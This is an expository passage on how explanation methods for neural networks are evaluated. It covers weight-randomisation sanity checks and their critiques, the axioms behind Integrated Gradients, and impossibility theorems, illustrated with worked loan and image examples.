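Their first explanation for the disagreement is that SSIM gives better results to noisy heatmaps. For one small window of two maps, A and B, the formula is:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average value in the window, σ² is the variance, and σ_AB is the covariance, which measures how closely the two maps rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps have equal averages, the first bracket is 1. If they also have the same variance v and are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second bracket is C₂ / (2v + C₂). A common value of C₂ for maps with values between 0 and 1 is 0.0009. With that value and v = 0.05, SSIM is about 0.009.

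Binder and colleagues proved that zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM, as long as the averages are fixed and the covariance isn't negative. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get close to the best possible score on the randomisation test, even though it ignores the network.

Noise can also help a real method. Suppose a method's heatmaps before and after randomisation have a variance of 0.05 and a covariance of 0.04. Someone then adds unrelated noise, also with a variance of 0.05, to both maps:

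| | Variance of each map | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| With noise | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The noise halves the similarity, although the method depends on the weights no more than it did before.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, with very different values for neighbouring pixels. Binder and colleagues argue that this is why gradient methods get such low SSIM scores. They proved similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between rescaled maps, so switching to either measure doesn't help. Two unrelated maps whose values average zero have an average squared difference of 2 after rescaling, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in their experiments.

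However, unlike added noise, the gradient is always the same for a given network and image, and it correctly describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the image. Its pattern may therefore change after randomisation because the network's responses changed. A low SSIM could result from either this or noise, so it is poor evidence that the gradient is more faithful than LRP, but it isn't evidence that the gradient is unfaithful either.

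### What remains after scrambling

Their second explanation is that the network's lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test, because cascading randomisation starts at the top. If those layers ignore a feature, the output can't depend on it, whatever the layers above do.

For example, suppose the lower layer of a loan model calculates two quantities, income minus debts and the number of late payments, and ignores the applicant's postcode. The upper layer multiplies the first quantity by 2 and the second by −3. An evaluator replaces these weights with 0.5 and 1:

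| Feature | Gradient before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 0.5 |
| Debts | −2 | −0.5 |
| Late payments | −3 | 1 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 |

A faithful explanation must give the postcode zero importance both before and after randomisation. In a photograph, the network might ignore most of the pixels, and the zeros shared by the two explanations would keep their similarity high. The black pixels in MNIST images had the same effect, but the explanation method produced those zeros, whereas here the network does ignore the pixels.

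Binder and colleagues looked for this effect by keeping the lower part of a VGG-16 network, up to layer 12, and randomising the rest with five different sets of weights. LRP still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still gave little importance to grass, skin and the surface of a lake. When they used LRP to explain the activity at layer 12 instead of the final output, the lake and the grass were already unimportant. This fits the argument, but LRP heatmaps aren't independent evidence that the network ignores the lake. Altering the lake and measuring the response at layer 12 would have been a more direct check.

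#### Strong signals tend to stay strong

A feature that strongly activates the lower layers is also likely to remain important after randomisation. Suppose a unit in the first scrambled layer receives signals from a strong group of channels and a weak group, where every strong signal is at least K times as large as every weak one. An evaluator gives the unit random weights that average zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution is at least as large is no more than:

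(1/π) × arctan( (1/K) × √(number of weak channels / number of strong channels) )

With ten channels in each group and K = 5, this probability is about 6%. Even with 90 weak channels and ten strong ones, it is only about 17%. Binder and colleagues calculated such probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks and found them to be low.

Methods such as LRP and gradient times input base importance on the signal multiplied by its weight, so after randomisation their heatmaps should still highlight the areas that produced strong signals. The plain gradient doesn't multiply by the signal, so this argument doesn't apply to it. The argument also doesn't apply to signs, because the strong group's total is as likely to be negative as positive after randomisation. A comparison that ignores signs will therefore find more similarity than one that keeps them. Binder and colleagues,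 like Sundararajan and Taly, recommend keeping the signs.

#### Skip connections

Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output. If an evaluator scrambles the layer, the copy still gets through. Locally, such a network behaves like the sum of two parts:

output = part that depends on the scrambled weights + part that does not

Suppose the part of a model's output that doesn't depend on the randomised layer's weights is 4x₁ + x₂, and that layer adds x₂ before randomisation and −0.5x₂ afterwards. The gradient changes from (4, 2) to (4, 0.5), so a faithful explanation should still give x₁ an importance of 4.

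Binder and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-34. After they randomised one layer near the top, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP heatmap barely changed. They then split the heatmap into the part from the skip connection, which was almost the same as before, and the weaker part from the randomised layer, which was very different. This is the clearest case in which a faithful explanation should survive, because the network still computes much of what it did before.

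They suggest leaving out features that the lower layers ignore, and removing the part of the explanation that comes through skip connections. But the second fix has to be designed separately for each type of network, so the test would lose its main attraction, which is that it works the same way on all of them. They advise using the test only to check whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, and not to rank methods that pass.

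These arguments are strongest when part of the network keeps its trained weights. They are a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation. Its heatmap for the X-rays of children's bones looked the same even after Adebayo and colleagues had replaced all the weights, when no trained lower layers remained to cause the similarity.

### The verdict depends on the task

A heatmap might also stay the same after randomisation because it is correct for both the trained and the random network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives the example of MNIST, where each image contains only a digit. A trained network has to use the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. Two similar heatmaps may therefore both be correct, so we can learn little about the explanation method from their similarity. Yona and Greenfeld think ImageNet may have the same problem to some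 extent, because its photographs usually have one main object in the centre.

They treat the task as a confounder, a factor that influences both of the things an experimenter is comparing. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the evaluator uses. To correct for this, they define the effect of training on a heatmap as an average over several tasks:

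effect for image x = Σ over tasks t of [ S(x, network trained on t) − S(x, random network) ] × P(t given x)

S is the heatmap, and P(t given x) is the probability that image x came from task t. The original test uses only one ordinary task, such as recognising digits. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which a network that had learned nothing should have a different heatmap from a trained one. They compared Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, with the plain gradient, which had passed:

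| Images | What the network had to identify | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, half of them with the bottom half deleted | Whether the digit was complete | Guided Backpropagation's maps for the trained and random networks clearly differed |
| MNIST digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added | For one network, the addition; for another, the digit | Both methods highlighted the object that each network had to identify |
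| Pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon | The object from a chosen group of five classes, which included espresso but not baboon | Both methods highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one |

The second experiment is especially useful because both networks were 99% accurate and received the same kind of images. Their heatmaps still differed according to what each network had learned, so Guided Backpropagation must depend on the weights in this case.

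Yona and Greenfeld judged the heatmaps by eye and didn't report similarity scores, so their results can't show which of the two methods is more sensitive. Their version of the test is also very easy to pass, because a method only needs an average difference above zero. Unless the differences cancel out, it can pass by responding to training on just one of the tasks. They acknowledge that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods.

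The original failures still matter to people whose task resembles the test's. A doctor who examines X-rays with a single bone structure in the centre gains little from knowing that Guided Backpropagation can distinguish an espresso from a baboon. If its heatmap looks the same for a trained and a random network on these X-rays, the heatmap can't help the doctor find mistakes in what the network has learned, even if it correctly describes both networks.

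Binder and colleagues cite a similar result by Kokhlikyan and others, who ran randomisation tests on image and text classifiers in 2021. The same methods gave very different results when the model and task changed. Together with Padmanabhan and colleagues' results for object detectors, this suggests that a randomisation test should use the network and data that people intend to explain.

### Two repaired tests

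In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the randomisation test without designing new tasks. They first examined Binder and colleagues' suggestion of scrambling layers from the bottom up, so that no trained layers remain beneath the scrambled ones.

When Hedström and colleagues randomised one layer at the top or bottom of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing. But the heatmaps changed much faster when randomisation started at the bottom. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and a version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomisation from the top, now changed clearly. This supports the argument about lower layers. A network with randomised top layers can lose all its accuracy while still detecting the same features, because those layers connect the features to the wrong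 labels. However, the order of randomisation had little effect on how the methods ranked, so it can't fully explain the differences between them.

#### Averaging over noisy inputs

To deal with noise in the heatmaps, Hedström and colleagues proposed a smoothed version of the test, called sMPRT:

1. Make 50 copies of the image, each with slightly different random noise.
2. Explain the original network's output for every copy, and average the 50 heatmaps.
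3. Do the same for the randomised network.
4. Calculate the SSIM between the two averages.

If part of a heatmap is noise that varies from copy to copy, averaging should remove most of it and leave the stable part. As Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, the similarity rose strongly for gradient methods and hardly at all for Guided Backpropagation and a version of LRP. But the methods remained far apart:

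| Network | Largest SSIM gap between methods, original test | Largest gap, smoothed test |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Smoothing closed only about a tenth of the gap between the methods. Either noise explains a small part of that gap, or averaging 50 copies leaves much of the noise in place. The second possibility seems less likely, because the results changed little when Hedström and colleagues increased the number of copies to 300.

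The smoothed test treats noise as a defect of the measurement, not part of the explanation. This is questionable, as Hedström and colleagues recognise, because people who use the plain gradient see the noisy version. Applying the smoothed test to the gradient also more or less tests SmoothGrad, which does the same averaging.

#### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The other repair, eMPRT, doesn't compare the two heatmaps directly. It measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when the evaluator randomises the whole network:

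score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Hedström and colleagues define complexity as the entropy of a histogram of the heatmap's values. They use 100 bins and calculate −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values are spread evenly across the bins.

Suppose a heatmap has ten pixels, with eight values in one bin and two in another, which gives an entropy of 0.50. After randomisation, the values are spread evenly over five bins, and the entropy rises to 1.61. The score is (1.61 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 2.2. A map of random numbers has roughly the same entropy both times, so its score should be close to zero. The score therefore improves on SSIM, which gives random maps nearly the best possible result. Comparing only the original network with a fully randomised one also avoids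 the problem of trained lower layers.

The new assumption is that a faithful explanation of a random network should be more complex than one of a trained network. Hedström and colleagues justify this by noting that a random network's output is more disordered, with probability spread over many classes. But a network can spread probability over many classes and still depend on only a few pixels. Suppose the trained network relies on two of the ten pixels and the random network on a different two. Faithful heatmaps of the two networks could both have an entropy of 0.50, so the score would be zero even though every important pixel had changed.

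The opposite error is also possible, because a histogram doesn't record which pixel has which value. A method could rank the pixels in the same order for every network and still score 2.2, as long as its values became more evenly spread.

Hedström and colleagues applied the complexity test to ten explanation methods and a random map, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a smaller network on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was consistently best. Guided Backpropagation ranked above gradient methods such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. The random map ranked lower than it had in the original test, but it sometimes ranked above GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, which makes the ranking hard to trust even though the margins were small.

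They also used MetaQuantus to check how consistent the three tests were. One of the repaired versions had the highest score in all 16 comparisons, though often by very little. In one comparison on VGG-16, the scores were 0.651 for the complexity test, 0.650 for the original and 0.649 for the smoothed test. Greater consistency doesn't make the assumption about complexity more likely to be true.

All ten methods responded to randomisation to some extent, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that they all pass a simple check of whether an explanation depends on the model's weights. This includes Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the check by Adebayo and colleagues.

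### Comparing how far the model and the explanation move

Each of these tests requires the explanation to change a lot, without measuring how much the network's behaviour has changed. *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) introduces Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), which compares the two changes. Its premise is that an explanation should change a lot when the model's function does, and only a little when the function hardly changes.

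A simplified version of the idea, without GEF's geometry, is a rank correlation over several disturbances:

alignment = rank correlation ( how far the model's outputs move, how far the explanation moves )

Suppose an evaluator disturbs a network's weights in four ways and measures these distances:

| What moves | First disturbance | Second | Third | Fourth | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | – |
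| An explanation that follows the model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A random map | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 |
| An edge map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None, because it never moves |

An evaluator who used only the fourth disturbance and preferred the largest change would choose the random map. An evaluator who used the correlation would choose the explanation that follows the model, even though that explanation changes only half as much as the outputs do after the two largest disturbances.

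GEF measures movement with differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. Hedström and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations overlooked the geometry a model learns and the non-linear way it maps inputs to outputs. According to a report on *Explaining4.0*, the University of Potsdam project that developed GEF, the aim was to correct simplifying assumptions, such as treating a model as linear or expecting a disturbance always to have the same effect. The project also produced a more efficient version, Fast-GEF.

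GEF needs no threshold for how much change is enough, and it works for more than heatmaps. Hedström and colleagues used it to compare explanation methods for text, images and tables. The methods included local linear approximations, language models that write explanations of another model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features.

The premise deals with both of Binder and colleagues' objections fairly well. Noise no longer helps an explanation score well, because a random map changes about as much after a small disturbance as after a large one. When a skip connection carries most of the signal past a scrambled layer, the explanation doesn't have to change much, because the outputs will not have changed much either.

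It is less successful against Yona and Greenfeld's objection. Randomising a digit-recognising network changes its outputs completely, but faithful heatmaps of the original and randomised networks may both highlight the digit. An explanation that correctly stayed the same would then look poorly aligned. A simpler case is a lender adding 5 points to every applicant's score, which changes the outputs but not the reasons for them.

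A model's reasons can also change when its outputs don't. The loan models a and 5b − 4a produce the same score for each real applicant because the two income columns, a and b, are always equal. An evaluator who measures outputs only on real applications will see no change when one model replaces the other, but a faithful explanation has to change.

Finally, how far an explanation moves doesn't show whether it names the right features. Suppose a faulty program calculates the correct importance of every column in a loan application but always swaps the labels for income and age. Its explanations move exactly as far as the correct ones after every disturbance, so they get the same alignment score while giving applicants the wrong reasons.

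## Pass-or-fail tests and what a pass shows

An explanation program that swaps the labels for income and age would pass a weight-randomisation test, because its explanations change whenever the model's weights do. It would fail a simple test that requires any feature the model ignores to get zero importance. If a model uses income and ignores age, the program gives all of income's importance to age.

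Researchers call a rule like this an axiom. Axioms and randomisation tests are both pass-or-fail, but a randomisation test gives a result for the particular models and inputs tested, while a proof settles whether a method obeys an axiom and covers every model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such a result is a theorem about the method, so it doesn't depend on the data set.

### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

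Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to axioms because no experiment they could think of separated a bad explanation method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural input. Their axioms apply to attributions that compare an input with a baseline:

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
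- Sensitivity (b): if the model's function doesn't depend on a feature, that feature always gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every possible input, their attributions are identical.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

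The two versions of sensitivity are easy to confuse. When Arias-Duart and colleagues list the axioms, the one they call "sensitivity" is version (b).

The gradient fails version (a). Suppose a model's output equals its single input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in output.

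Completeness is less obvious with two features. Suppose the model is f = a²b, the baseline is (0, 0), and the input is a = 1 and b = 3. The model outputs 0 for the baseline and 3 for the input.

1. After a fraction t of the straight path from the baseline to the input, a = t and b = 3t.
2. The gradient for a is 2ab = 6t², and the gradient for b is a² = t².
3. The average of t² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average gradients are 2 and 1/3.
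4. Multiplying by the distances, 1 and 3, gives attributions of 2 for a and 1 for b. They add up to 3.

Gradient times input gives 6 and 3, which add up to three times the actual difference. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use a model's output as an amount, such as an estimated insurance premium.

Integrated Gradients isn't the only method that satisfies all five axioms. Any path on which the features move steadily from the baseline to the input defines another one, and so does an average over such paths:

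| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Integrated Gradients) | 2 | 1 |
| Change a first, then b | 0 | 3 |
| Change b first, then a | 3 | 0 |
| Average of the two previous rows (Shapley values) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

To narrow the choice, Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry condition. Two features must get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. They proved that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always meets this condition. Shapley values also meet it, by averaging over several paths. For a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to the first feature, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues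 admit that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

### Input invariance and the choice of baseline

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed another axiom, input invariance, in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. It requires an explanation method to mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input, so a transformation that does not affect the model should not affect the explanation.

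They checked this with two networks that read MNIST digits. The first takes pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's biases (the constants it adds to its weighted sums) to cancel the change. The two networks have identical weights and give identical outputs for the same digit. A version with a single white pixel shows what happens to the explanations. Let the first network be 2x and the second 2x + 2:

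| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the white pixel | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 2 | 2 |

For the digits too, the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline each produced the same heatmaps for both networks. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produced different heatmaps for the two networks.

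Kindermans and colleagues then tried uneven shifts. When they added a checkered pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to match, Integrated Gradients failed with both baselines. They also calculated a shift from a hand-drawn cat, and several methods then showed a cat in the explanation of a digit. PatternAttribution passed every time. It takes its reference point from the way the data vary, so it corrects for the shift.

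Whether this counts against Integrated Gradients depends on what "the same baseline" means. A baseline of zero is a black image on the first network's scale and a white image on the second's, so a faithful method should give different attributions for the two networks. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes an axiom called affine scale invariance, under which attributions stay the same if someone shifts the input and the baseline together and adjusts the model to match. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom, so adding the checkered pattern or the cat to the baseline as well would have left the heatmaps unchanged.

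So the experiment shows a fault in rules such as "always use zeros", not in the formula. The fault is still a practical problem. Kindermans and colleagues stress that the method doesn't determine its own reference point. Software often rescales images before a network receives them, so a user who leaves the baseline at zero may not know which image that represents.

No baseline suits every purpose. Zero, for instance, is not a neutral value for blood pressure. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that medical explanations should use a counterfactual baseline, meaning an input similar to the patient's that the model would classify differently. It proves that, if the model is smooth enough, the upper bound on a baseline's error is lower when the baseline is closer to the ideal counterfactual. But it defines error as the distance from the attributions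 that the ideal counterfactual would give, so the proof assumes that this is the right comparison.

### What a failure and a pass are worth

All these evaluations assume that a faithful method would respond in a certain way. If that assumption is true, a method that doesn't respond that way isn't faithful. But a method that does may still be unfaithful, which is why researchers treat passing the weight randomisation test as only a minimum requirement.

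In practice, both the premise and the measurement can be wrong, so even a failure counts only by degrees. Suppose that 20% of the available methods are faithful enough for some purpose. With invented pass rates for three tests, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a method is faithful once its result is known:

| Test | Faithful methods that pass | Unfaithful methods that pass | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
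|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound premise, easy to pass | 95% | 70% | 25% | 4% |
| Doubtful premise, easy to pass | 75% | 70% | 21% | 17% |
| Sound premise, hard to pass | 95% | 10% | 70% | 1% |

If a test's premise is sound, failing it nearly rules a method out, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness unless most unfaithful methods fail. Neither result is strong evidence if the premise is doubtful. The constant-shift experiment has a doubtful premise when the evaluator keeps the baseline at zero, because a faithful method's explanation may then change for good reason.

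Whether an explanation should satisfy implementation invariance also depends on its purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that LRP violates this axiom. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without it, attributions may include information about details such as the network's architecture. That is a defect for a loan applicant who wants to know how the decision depends on the application, but a developer who wants to know how this particular network arrives at its output may need that information.

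### Useless methods that pass

A random map passes weight randomisation, and it can still pass if the evaluator also explains the same network twice and rejects any method that gives two different maps. A program can generate its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines all the rest, and calculate that seed from the network's weights. The same network then always gets the same map, and a scrambled network gets an unrelated one.

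This seeded map also passes the constant-shift test, because the two networks have the same weights and differ only in their biases. It satisfies sensitivity (a) as long as none of its numbers is exactly zero:

| Method | Sensitivity (a) | Subtracting 1 from every pixel | Weight randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Fail in the original test |
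| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | Pass | Fail | Depends on the measure |
| Seeded random map | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The only method that passes three tests produces random numbers, which explain nothing. It would fail a completeness test because the numbers don't add up to the required total, but other useless methods would pass. For example, a method could attribute the whole difference in output to one arbitrary feature, such as the first column of the loan table. If that column is the applicant's age, every explanation would attribute the difference to age alone.

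This method satisfies completeness, implementation invariance and linearity, but it breaks sensitivity (b) when the model ignores age. It also breaks sensitivity (a) when the input and the baseline differ only in some other column. (Sundararajan and colleagues remark that completeness implies sensitivity (a). That is true of methods like theirs, which give zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, but not of every complete method.)

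Both problems are fixed if the method instead gives the whole difference to the first column that the model uses and whose value differs from the baseline. The method then satisfies completeness, implementation invariance and both versions of sensitivity. But if a model relies heavily on late payments and very slightly on age, and age comes first, the method still attributes the whole difference to age. Of the five axioms, only linearity rules this method out.

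Satisfying all five doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. Four methods in the table of paths satisfy them all, but two of these give opposite answers. Integrated Gradients also satisfies all five, but it had low Focus scores.

### Where failure begins

Similarity between two heatmaps is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much similarity counts as a failure. Researchers often decide by eye. *SUNY* (2023) concludes that its explanations pass the cascading test because they changed significantly for one example image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that SmoothGrad passes, although it describes SmoothGrad's map of the randomised network as a noisy edge detector. It is more critical of gradient times input because the outline of the bird stays visible throughout. Both maps kept some of the image's edges, so another reader might have passed both methods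 or failed both.

A numerical threshold makes the decision repeatable but no less arbitrary. With a limit of 0.4, methods with similarities of 0.02 and 0.39 both pass, while one with 0.41 fails. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Jeanneret and colleagues found more similarity between the same pairs of heatmaps with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation, so if the limit fell between the two values, a method would fail by Pearson correlation and pass by rank correlation.

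It is better to set the limit from data, as Lucatelli and colleagues did by measuring how similar the explanations of several random networks were to each other. This shows whether training affected the explanation at all, but not how large the effect should have been.

Checking even an axiom on a computer requires a threshold for how large an error to accept. Software approximates Integrated Gradients by adding up gradients at a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider 20 to 300 enough. For a²b, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives attributions that add up to 3.23 with 20 steps and 3.02 with 300, instead of exactly 3.

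Pass-or-fail tests also give no way to choose between methods that pass. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed a full weight randomisation test on an artificial data set, so the test gave no reason to prefer one. The modified test by Yona and Greenfeld had the same limitation. Ranking methods by how wide a margin they pass by would turn the result back into a numeric score, and for weight randomisation, noise improves that score.

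### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a method can satisfy axioms and still give its user no information about the question they care about. The proof covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It assumes that the range of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near an input doesn't determine its behaviour further away, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

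A user must use an attribution to answer a question about the model, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Under these assumptions, no rule for turning the attribution into an answer is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline income be 0 and the applicant's income 1, in some suitable unit. Model A's score equals the income. Model B's score is 1.5 times the income up to 0.8, and 2 minus the income after that:

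| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Score at the applicant's income | 1 | 1 |
| Any complete attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Score if income rises to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

With one feature, completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for both models. But a rise in income helps the applicant under model A and harms them under model B. The gradient distinguishes the two models, even though it is neither complete nor sensitive in sense (a). Running each model again with an income of 1.1 also distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of check more generally, saying that once someone has defined the question, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than a complicated attribution method.

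The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about the networks they use. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) gives some evidence of how often this happens in recourse, which means changing a decision by changing one's circumstances. In one of its credit data sets, 48.1% of SHAP explanations highlighted monthly income. The person could have won approval by changing their income alone in only about a fifth of those cases.

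The theorem limits how much anyone can infer from a method's attributions, but some later descriptions of it are wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But Integrated Gradients satisfies both the completeness and linearity axioms, so the two are compatible.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If two equally good models rely on different features from a strongly correlated pair, a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking has to be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied, which makes it incomplete. The proof has a computer-checked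 version.

#### Are the axioms too strict or too weak?

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that a method satisfying completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity must equal the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also changes smoothly with the model, the remainder is limited by how curved the model's function is. For a linear model, the remainder is zero and all such methods give the same attributions, so the differences between methods on a²b come from its curvature.

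So the axioms settle the answer for models that are almost linear, where people least need help. The limit on the remainder also grows with the number of features, so it may allow large differences for a photograph with thousands of pixels. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the linearity axiom. They start with very simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, choose an attribution for each box, and use these to build the attribution for any other model. One choice of attributions for the boxes gives partial dependence plots and other choices give other known methods, so someone still has to choose between them.

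In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask for less than faithfulness. They start with all the models a user considers possible that give the observed output, then discard those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs than the full starting set could. They point out that an explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but useless, and it fails this test because it rules out no models.

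Many popular methods also fail if the user knows little about the model. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny ripple at the applicant's income could give the gradient any value without affecting other predictions. The gradient succeeds with models A and B because both are straight lines near the applicant's income, which other differentiable functions may not be. Gradients become informative if the user knows that they are limited in size and can't change too quickly. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a known maximum depth. Every tree that a lender uses has some maximum depth, but a method counts as informative here if it rules out anything at all, even very little.

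The same group proposes a practical remedy in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). Whoever provides an explanation should attach a card stating where it holds. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses a loan to an applicant without savings, and the explanation advises the applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that any larger amount would also work, that the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account, and that changing jobs might alter the decision. The applicant can act on this information, but not on a certificate that the method satisfies completeness.

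### Excluding a method for a stated purpose

Pass-or-fail tests are most useful when someone has decided what the explanation is for, because each test rests on an assumption about what an explanation should do, and the purpose can justify that assumption. An insurer that has to divide a premium among its causes can rule out the gradient, because the gradient's values don't add up to the premium. An applicant who asks whether a slightly higher income would help needs something closer to the gradient, and can rule out any method that reports only a complete attribution. A hospital looking for mistakes in an X-ray network can rule out any method that fails the weight randomisation test on that network.

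Ruling out a method this way also takes little work, because one counterexample is enough to show that it breaks an axiom, and finding one doesn't require knowing the correct explanation of a real network. The same checks catch programming errors. If a program for Integrated Gradients returns attributions that add up to 9 when the output changed by 3, and using more integration steps doesn't close the gap, the developer knows that the code is wrong before using it to explain real decisions.

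## Numeric scores and what a ranking means

A lender or hospital that has ruled out the unsuitable explanation methods may still have several left. It can rank these with a numeric score, but not with pass-or-fail tests. A score can also show a method improving gradually, while a pass-or-fail result changes only when the method reaches the passing threshold.

Evaluators can also average a score over many inputs and test whether a difference between two methods could be due to chance. Suppose method A scores 0.01 higher than method B on average, and the difference varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 images, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1 / √100 = 0.01, as large as A's lead, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.001, so the same lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

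The larger sample shows that A would probably also lead on other images of the same kind. It doesn't show that a lead of 0.01 matters, or that the score measures faithfulness. If grey squares distort the network's output, using 10,000 images only measures that distortion more precisely. The average may also hide a few images that A explains very badly.

### The case for degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness itself is a matter of degree. They had noticed a trend in which researchers found a case where an explanation method went wrong and concluded that the method was not faithful. They consider this unproductive, for the following reasons:

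1. An explanation is an approximation of the model's reasoning, so it loses information.
2. There will therefore be some inputs for which the explanation and the reasoning differ.
3. Anyone who searches for long enough will find such an input for almost any method, so the verdict "not faithful" says little about which method to use.

Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to be able to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. How faithful a method is could depend on the model and task. For example, a method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. Faithfulness could also depend on the input, so people could trust a method for some kinds of cases, or even for a single decision. Jacovi and Goldberg leave it to others to work out how to measure these degrees of faithfulness.

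The argument that an explanation must be wrong because it leaves out information is questionable. It works for explanations that people read as an account of the model's whole reasoning, but a narrower claim can be strictly true. For example, a gradient leaves out almost everything about a network and is still exactly right about the effect of tiny changes to the input.

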